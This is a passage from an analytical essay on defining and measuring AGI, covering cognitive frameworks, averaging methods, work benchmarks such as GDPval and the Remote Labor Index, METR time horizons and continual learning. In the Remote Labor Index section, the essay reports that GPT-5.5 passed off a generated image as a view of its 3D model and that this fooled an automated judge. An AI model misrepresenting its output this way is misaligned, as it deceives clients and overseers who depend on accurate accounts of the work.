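| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4% | 4% |
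| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's marks are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction (2%), planning (1%) and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe (2%). It got half marks for induction (2% out of 4%) and nothing for adaptation (1%), where it had to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its attempts. The storage tests include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel the user shared the day before. One sample retrieval question asks which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a model passes by pointing out that he never fought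 there. GPT-5 scored zero on avoiding made-up answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they set no fixed exam. Human graders decide whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Doing well on a particular dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient. Graders should rephrase questions in case the developer trained the model on the originals. This approach makes the definition harder to game than an ordinary benchmark but less exact, since two graders can give the same system different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the definition does not make clear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it through each task.

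GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. At least 12 of those points came from tasks involving images or sound, most of which GPT-4 could not attempt. Seeing and hearing are useful, but they are not obviously part of general intelligence. A deaf professor would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, yet nobody would say she lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote DeepMind's later framework, accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

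Some of the smaller weights are also hard to defend. Quickly drawing circles with a mouse counts as much as planning, and deduction counts as much as keeping a beat and judging musical notes combined. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they admit that other weights could be reasonable. The total therefore depends partly on choices that the psychological theory does not determine.

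The scores are also getting old. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review published in April, quoted the same two totals. Those models date from 2023 and 2025, and frontier models have improved a great deal since, most obviously at learning games without instructions. But because each domain contributes at most 10% to the total, even perfect on-the-spot reasoning would raise GPT-5's score only from 57% to 60%. Long-term memory storage could change the total much more, though graders would have to decide whether notes that a harness saves between sessions count as memory.

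### Do workarounds count?

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give little credit for those notes. They complain about "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses. For example, a programmer may give a model an entire codebase to read at the start of every session because it can't remember the code from the day before. Connecting the model to a search engine reduces the number of facts it invents but doesn't improve its recall. They think such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality.

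The two DeepMind papers judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. Morris and colleagues made "capabilities, not processes" the first of their six principles for defining AGI, and Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools. On this view, looking up every fact is not a flaw if the system always gets the facts right. But Burnell and colleagues concede that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures only its ability to search.

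This disagreement may matter less than it seems, because a brittle workaround should eventually fail visibly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rereading everything will not work for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, testers could expose the weakness with a task that takes weeks, without deciding whether notes are real memory. If the system succeeded, it would be hard to say what it lacked.

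### Can strengths make up for a zero?

Adding up the ten domains gives GPT-5 more than half marks, even though it got nothing for storing long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average like this lets strong abilities hide a complete failure in an essential one. He proposes a family of averages that can be more or less forgiving:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

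- s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains, here written as fractions of full marks.
- p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, also known as the arithmetic mean.
- At p = 0, where the formula itself breaks down, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together.
- At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still.

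A system with two abilities, one at 100% and the other at 4%, has an arithmetic mean of 52%, a geometric mean of 20% and a harmonic mean of about 8%. To avoid relying on a single value of p, Fourati plotted the result for every p from −1 to 1 and took the average height of the curve, which he calls the area-under-the-curve score.

He applied this to a version of GPT-5's profile that adds up to 58%, one point more than in the table above. The geometric mean was 16%, and the area-under-the-curve score was 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

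The 16% is not really a measurement of GPT-5, because it depends heavily on the number Fourati substituted for a zero score. A single zero would make the geometric mean of all ten scores zero, so he replaced zeros with 0.000001, which he calls a stability constant. The other nine scores multiply to about 0.0091, and the tenth root of that is 0.625. The tenth root of 0.000001 is 0.251, and multiplying the two roots gives 0.157, or 16%.

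| Score used for long-term memory storage | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.000001 (Fourati's choice) | 16% |
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 55% |

No test could distinguish a memory score of 0.000001 from one of 0.01, or either from zero. But replacing 0.000001 with 0.01 more than doubles the geometric mean and, by the same arithmetic, raises the area-under-the-curve score from 24% to about 36%. The geometric mean also depends on the scale used. Fourati's equation uses scores from 0 to 100, but his constant produces the published 16% only on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 100 scale, it would give about 10%.

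Fourati also says that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because the proportion of puzzles a model solves and the height of this curve have no common unit. No one would infer from GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the same benchmark that its abilities were almost perfectly even.

His underlying point holds despite these problems. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30% would add only three points to GPT-5's ordinary average, but it would probably make the system much more useful than three points in a strong domain would. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% for storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

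However, a system that scores zero in any domain cannot be declared an AGI under their definition, which requires a score of 100%. Each domain counts for at most 10%, so excellent mathematics cannot make up for missing memory. The ordinary average misleads people only about how close a system is to AGI. None of Fourati's averages can settle that, because nobody knows how hard the remaining points will be to get.

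A single severe weakness may also not deserve so much weight. Suppose an accident left a well-educated woman unable to form new memories but still able to reason, talk and do mathematics as well as before. The geometric mean of her scores would be close to zero. She would need a lot of help and could not do most jobs, but many people would still say she had general intelligence. The stricter averages seem to measure how well someone could manage alone, which is important but not quite the same as general intelligence.

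### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of averaging domains by not producing a total at all. Their 2026 framework has ten faculties, and a system gets a separate result for each. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
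- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Testers would give the system many private tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then work out what percentage of these people the system outperformed in each faculty. For example, a system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 10th for learning.

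The human sample is an important improvement on earlier attempts, including Hendrycks's, which Burnell and colleagues say lack robust comparisons with human performance. A percentile is also easier to interpret than a mark out of ten, because getting 70% of reasoning questions right could be excellent or terrible, depending on how people do.

Burnell and colleagues think a system below the median in any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further checks, because no sample captures everything that people can do. They do not say which of these profiles would make a system an AGI. Results can vary widely when a system repeats the same task, so each percentile would need a margin of error.

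The paper gives three hypothetical example profiles and scores no real system, partly because good tests for several faculties did not yet exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties were public, so developers might have trained models on them. The team was working with academics to build new tests. Three of the four gaps are in faculties that have no domain of their own in Hendrycks's list, which suggests that a model's known profile depends partly on what researchers have found easy to test.

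The two lists also treat speed and reading differently. Speed is worth a tenth of Hendrycks's score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking. They would measure it separately for each faculty. People read with their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives text directly. Burnell and colleagues say an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

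### General intelligence in people and machines

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a more specific sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, g, was responsible. Researchers measure g by finding the combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people, typically 40–60% of it. Psychologists have since confirmed Spearman's pattern many times but still argue about whether g is a real capacity of the mind or only a summary of the scores.

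Because the correlations are positive but far from perfect, few people are above average at everything. Suppose every pair of DeepMind's ten faculties had a correlation of 0.5, so that g captured 55% of the variation. On standard statistical assumptions, only about one adult in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system that managed this would be well ahead of a typical person, so the requirement is stricter than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues also set a demanding standard, noting that 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree.

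Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar general factor in AI models by treating them like people taking a set of tests. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models tested on the same five benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found about 66%. Taken at face value, these figures mean AI models have a stronger general factor than people.

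These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, as Krakauer partly acknowledges. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will be correlated if the sample covers several years. Likewise, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. Models also train on overlapping text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

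The "fall" in Krakauer's title is even less certain. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length. Krakauer suggests that abilities which had improved together were starting to improve separately. But with only four models, even unrelated scores would on average produce a first factor that captured about 60% of the variation. The newest models also had nearly full marks on some of the older benchmarks, which leaves little variation in their scores. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor, and the same caution should apply to the general factor's decline.

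Krakauer also thinks that saying a model is approaching AGI should be a claim about these correlations. This seems wrong, because a correlation describes how the members of a group differ from one another, and people who ask about AGI usually want to know what one system can do. If every model got full marks on every test, their scores would not vary, so there would be no general factor, yet the models would be as general as the tests could show.

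The correlations do raise a good objection to tests based on human psychology. Psychologists derived the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list from differences between people, and machine abilities may not divide up in the same way. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories would be a very strange result for a person. Both frameworks came out before Krakauer's paper, but they partly answer the objection. Hendrycks and colleagues start from people because people are "the only existing example of general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues present their list as a starting point because they expect that some human abilities will turn out to be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have others that people lack. Morris and colleagues had already warned that many human tests might not measure the same thing in a computer.

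Those answers are good enough if the list only catalogues what people can do, because whether a system matches people on those items doesn't depend on how its abilities are related. They are less convincing when a short test is used as evidence of a broad ability. One of Hendrycks's planning questions involves a two-week trip to three cities, with limited flights and a friend to meet on certain days. A person who solves it can probably also plan a house move, because these skills tend to go together in people, but a model that solves it may have become good only at puzzles about flights.

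Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* why more questions of the same kind would not help. A model's correct answers on a legal test might show general legal reasoning, or only an ability to answer questions about a text it has just received. Both explanations fit every answer on the test, but they predict different results on a task where the model has to find the relevant law itself. Testers have to change the kind of task to tell the two explanations apart, which is a good reason to vary the formats, as Burnell and colleagues insist.

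Even when an AI system has a list of abilities, it takes another inference to conclude that it can do useful work, and Reynolds argues that separate evidence for each step does not establish the whole chain. Companies that sell legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, on the grounds that the tools retrieved real documents before answering. Researchers who tested the tools found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

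## Can AI systems do most of the work people are paid for?

Testing a system on the work itself avoids some of these inferences. A company that needs a contract reviewed cares much more about whether the review is sound than about which mental faculties went into it. Economic definitions of AGI likewise focus on the work. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published this year focus less on a future AGI and more on the present, but people still quote the Charter's wording.

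Nilsson described the field's turn to specialised programs in 1995, and in 2005 he proposed an "employment test" for machines. Machines pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. He wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could learn a job, as a new employee does. If the test didn't require this ability to learn, a large enough collection of narrow programs could pass.

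Surveys of AI researchers use a third definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Definition | How much work? | How well? | At what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Not stated |
| Employment test | A fraction of human jobs | Acceptably | Not stated |
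| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Less than human workers |

### How much work is "most"?

If every job consisted of ten equally long tasks and an AI system could do only nine of them, it could do 90% of the tasks but no entire job. Measured by wages, its share of the work would be below 90% if the remaining tasks were the best paid, as they might well be.

Wages also change once machines can do the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human calculators, people who were paid to do arithmetic. When electronic calculators took over, few people could still earn money from arithmetic, and the human calculators moved to other work. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people currently earn money from, an AI system could keep taking over jobs and never reach "most". Anyone applying the Charter therefore needs to fix the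 list of jobs at some date. Mazeika and colleagues think that an AI system able to do all of today's remote work, without having learned only those tasks, would probably be general enough to do new jobs too.

The Charter does not exclude physical work, and HLMI's "every task" seems to include it. A system with no body could therefore be better than any lawyer or accountant and still not meet these definitions, because it could not do physical work such as fixing a leaking pipe. The main tests of AI at work leave out physical jobs, so perfect scores on all of them would not show that a system meets a definition that includes those jobs.

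Of the definitions, only high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates what systems can do from what businesses use them for, and notes that the surveys also ask about "full automation of labor", which requires both capability and adoption. The definitions are also vague about reliability. An employee who does excellent work on four days and makes up figures on the fifth does not outperform a competent colleague, even though their average score might be higher.

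### GDPval: AI against experienced professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of paid work, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. For each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

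Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager for a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer, using a price spreadsheet and international standards found online. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. The experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, while Claude's documents and slides looked better.

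By February 2026 the top figure was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. The model won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. Two equally good workers who tied that often would each win or tie 57% of the time, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well above parity.

More recent results come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second edition, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. Brand and Burnham explain that in the edition they reviewed, an AI judge compared models only with one another, so the ratings show which model is better but not how either compares with a professional.

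The original comparisons have weaknesses too. Some graders could probably guess which work came from a machine, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Brand and Burnham also wonder whether graders judged the work as paying customers would, or were swayed by how it looked.

A more serious limitation is that GDPval's instructions contain all the context for a task, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and which information matters. Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did worse when they received less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve talking to other people, specialist in-house software, or much unwritten knowledge. GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons, which is strong evidence that it could produce good reports from good instructions, but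 is not evidence that it could do 74% of anyone's job.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tested agents on complete projects instead. They bought most of these from experienced freelancers on the website Upwork, along with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The final 240 projects include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and music. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The median price was $200.

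Three evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The benchmark's main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent supplied an eight-second video instead of the eight-minute one the client wanted. Agents did better at separating vocals from music, designing logos and writing reports.

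The results also depend on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by their value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5, but GPT-5's were worth more, $1,180 against $858. These differences may be due to chance because there were so few successes, but anyone making a claim about "most work" still has to specify whether they are counting projects or money.

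Scores rose quickly after that. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. These three also led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranking in July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement came from the test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newest agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety did not publish scores for the older models under these conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models. Better models must account for part of it, because Fable 5 scored almost twice as high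 as Opus 4.8 in the same basic harness, although Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50.

That budget matters for any definition of AGI that includes cost. A client who gave Fable 5 all 240 projects and spent the full $150 on each would pay about $950 per acceptable result, compared with the professionals' average price of $633. The true figure would be lower, because many runs cost less than the limit and a sensible client would give the agent only the kinds of project it does well. But the client would also need to pay someone to pick out the acceptable results.

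Checking the work can be difficult. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model. But it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier AI models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. To notice the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and agents still do that kind of computer work badly.

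### Why the two results are so far apart

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval with its reasoning set to extra high, but completed 2.5% of the freelance projects with its reasoning set to medium. More reasoning might have helped with the projects, but the difference in settings seems very unlikely to explain a gap of almost 70 percentage points.

The main reason is probably the kind of output each benchmark requires. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing text, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has a larger share of visual and audio work, because its organisers removed projects that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. AI models were much better at writing than at animation or 3D design. Their tools added to the difficulty, because the agents used Linux machines, which do not run programs such as Photoshop, and had to use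 free substitutes.

The tests also set different standards. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two pieces of work, so a mediocre report can win if the other is worse. The Remote Labor Index also requires work that a reasonable client would accept.

Brand and Burnham suggest that the projects' length is another reason, since they take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. Later results from the Center for AI Safety make this less convincing, because models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on freelance projects that take people longer. For example, the models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some programming projects that would take a person hours.

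Both benchmarks give the agent only the relevant files, so neither tests whether it can find what it needs among irrelevant ones. Brand and Burnham compare them with APEX-Agents, whose tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers come with many irrelevant documents. The best model scored 30% in February, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. The irrelevant documents may have lowered the score, but so may the designers' revisions, which were meant to make the tasks hard for AI models.

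Neither percentage estimates the share of the economy that AI can handle, because each benchmark selects work in its own way. GDPval includes 44 occupations and no conversations with clients. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes tutoring and project management, where dealing with people is most of the job. A high score on one and a low score on the other are compatible, and they fit the jagged profile already seen in cognitive tests.

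### Longer workflows and partial credit

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, is meant to cover more of the economy. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from finance to brain imaging. Moving a running cheetah from one video into another would qualify as a task because it requires tracking the animal, cutting it out, compositing it and matching the colours, whereas applying a colour filter to a video would be too small.

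Programs mark the results against hidden reference answers, so the organisers accept only tasks with a checkable outcome. They would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Marking this way is cheap and consistent, but the restriction removes many of the decisions that clients pay designers and managers to make. Tasks that a program can mark are also the easiest for developers to train models on.

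In June 2026, agents fully completed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed fewer than 10% of the hardest tasks and fewer than half of the easiest. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists much higher scores from November, but they cover all 122 public tasks in a revised set, so they are not comparable with the June figures for the hardest tasks.

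| Model | Tasks fully completed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 26.5% |

Gemini leads Astra by four tasks, but they used different harnesses, so their order means little. The progress since GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to dismiss, although developers can train on public tasks. The organisers keep most tasks private and use those for the official ranking.

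The two columns differ by about 30 points for the best models. Which column is more relevant depends on who receives the work. An accountant may save hours by correcting a spreadsheet that is three-quarters right, as long as the errors are easy to find, but a business that wants to replace the accountant needs the whole spreadsheet right. The stricter column therefore fits the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" better.

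Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have caused confusion because some give credit for partly finished tasks and others don't. The benchmark consists of 108 professional tasks on a desktop computer, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) emphasises operating programs through their windows and menus, often several in one workflow. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for Astra includes partial credit. Comparing it with an earlier score of 20.6%, which counts only tasks completed in full, exaggerates the progress. A fairer comparison is between that 20.6% and the 44.3% that Snorkel AI lists for Claude Opus 5, which also counts only full completion. This suggests that the completion rate has roughly doubled.

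OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of agents. Because OpenAI is reporting on its own model, the score deserves less weight than an independent result.

Scores on more specialised tests vary widely. Among the leading results that Snorkel AI lists, the best agent completed 68.1% of a set of scientific workflows, 46.0% of a set of legal workflows, and 15.8% of tasks that involved building financial models in spreadsheets. A few of these scores might be low because the marking was unusually strict. Few of the tests report how often a second professional would pass, and professionals often disagree about what good work is, as GDPval's graders did. The 46.0% score on legal workflows could therefore be far below a typical lawyer's score or not very far below it.

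### How long a task can an AI system complete?

METR summarises the abilities of AI models with a time horizon instead of a percentage of tasks. As *Work Agents* (2026) explains, METR measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts, then estimates the length at which an agent succeeds at a chosen rate. The steps are:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them.
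2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR records which attempts succeed.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance.

One can write the curve as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

- t is how long the task takes a skilled person.
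- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon refers to how long a task takes a person. The agent itself may work for a few minutes, and it may still fail at some tasks that take a person less time than the horizon.

In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, or about half a working day. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and "at least 16 hours", or about two working days, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This increase took well under a year. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but the increase is much larger than the correction.

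Few employers would be happy with an even chance of success, and horizons at 80% are considerably shorter. If β is 1, the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. An 80% chance is odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 54 minutes, and the 99% horizon would be only about two minutes. The real curves can be steeper or flatter, and extrapolating to 99% is risky because a few badly designed tasks can make a nearly perfect agent look unreliable. Still, the calculation shows how a system can complete some half-day tasks and yet be too unreliable to do short ones unsupervised.

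METR has few long tasks because skilled people have to spend days on each one. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including plenty that the agent fails. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. In June, its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three incompatible values, none of which METR considered robust. A longer horizon on the same tasks would therefore be weak evidence of whether a newer model could manage a week's work.

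Horizons may also mean little outside software. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on its freelance projects, but it fitted badly because longer projects were no harder for the models. METR's trend is good evidence that agents can handle increasingly long programming tasks. But the claim that a 16-hour horizon means AI can now do any two-day job conflicts with the freelance results, where the best agent failed at more than four projects out of five.

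### From better scores to better output

In research that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Programming is among the things that agents do best, so AI should have a larger effect there than on other work.

Bottlenecks could explain much of the difference between activity and releases. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase). If the remaining work takes as long as before, the total time falls by about 23%, and a team can release 30% more software. The 36% figure is invented and happens to fit, but the example shows that AI could be extremely good at one part of a job and still have a modest effect on the whole, because people must still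 decide what to build, review it and fix what goes wrong.

The downloads are a problem especially for the Charter's definition, because whether work is "economically valuable" depends on what customers want as well as what workers produce. If developers release more programs but downloads don't rise in proportion, some of the extra work may have little value. But downloads may lag behind releases, or the new programs may be for small groups of users who value them highly.

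OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This fits Brand and Burnham's prediction that AI will take over more of the execution while people spend more time planning, delegating and checking. The study does not show that freelancers as a whole are better off, since clients may have stopped posting projects that AI can do for them. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its products create work.

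Researchers disagree about what the modest effects so far imply. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because businesses had to reorganise around them. On that view, an AI system could be capable of most work before the statistics showed it. Sun and colleagues think the tests are more to blame, because they have rewarded skills that differ from those real professional work requires. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, agents at a company that has already reorganised should be finishing whole jobs with little help. If the tests have overstated the agents' abilities, employees there will still be spending much of their day correcting them.

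## Which abilities are said to be missing?

Many sceptics think current AI systems fall short of AGI mainly because they can't learn on the job. An AI agent that has been corrected will often make the same mistake in its next session, unless someone has saved the correction in a file that it reads. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes such repeated errors as a general weakness of agents in long deployments. Sceptics also complain that AI systems invent facts, don't understand the physical world, have no physical skills and lack original ideas.

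### Why a deployed model stops learning

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills that last during use, after training has ended. An LLM's knowledge is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers set these before release, and conversations with users don't change them. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game as it plays, but it doesn't store what it learns in its weights.

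Developers have good reasons not to let models keep learning after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning might also behave differently for different people.

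There is also a technical obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys older knowledge. It happens because the same weights contribute to many answers. For example, a tiny network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, might answer a question by calculating w₁a + w₂b, where the numbers a and b describe the question.

- Both weights start at 1. For the question (1, 1), the network gives the right answer, 2.
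- For a new question, (1, 0), the right answer is 3, but the network gives 1.
- Training on the new question alone raises w₁ to 3. It leaves w₂ unchanged, because b is 0. The network now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has become 4.
- Training on both questions together can reach w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which gets both right.

Mixing old material with new, as in the last step, is called replay. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in LLMs, calls access to old data during training the most reliable protection against forgetting. But the more a model has learned, the more old material it has to train on again, so replay is a slow and expensive way to learn what happened at work that day.

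### What notes can and cannot replace

Developers mostly get around the problem by giving the model text to read. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had a window of about 2 million tokens, enough to hold about three months of work for someone who reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that learning within a long context might be enough. When the history doesn't fit, the harness can save notes or search a database and put the relevant passages into the window, which is called retrieval.

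These methods work well for details such as a customer's address or a preferred file format. It is less clear that they can replace practice, because a description of how to do something is often not enough to do it well.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much AI systems gain from experience. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database in which the columns have obscure names and some prices are in cents, others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks should need fewer searches later on. Halfway through, the database changes and some of the knowledge becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every question, then calculated:

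gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

Across six kinds of work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context window. It gained 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes. Models often stuck to an early mistaken belief despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping a model's full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is too sweeping, since GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with a memory tool called Mem0 and 20.1% with its full history. The test sequences were also only tens of problems long, which favours keeping everything.

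*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers newer models and professional work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments from the same job, and an agent must pass one to unlock the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes. Claude Opus 5, in the Claude Code harness, did best. With one chance to revise each failed submission after feedback, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

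The locked levels account for much of what looks like a serious failure of memory in those figures. An agent that had a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reached, and never got better or worse, would pass about 46% of the assignments and complete 24% of the tasks. We can therefore learn little about the agent's learning from the headline scores unless we also know how it would do without its notes.

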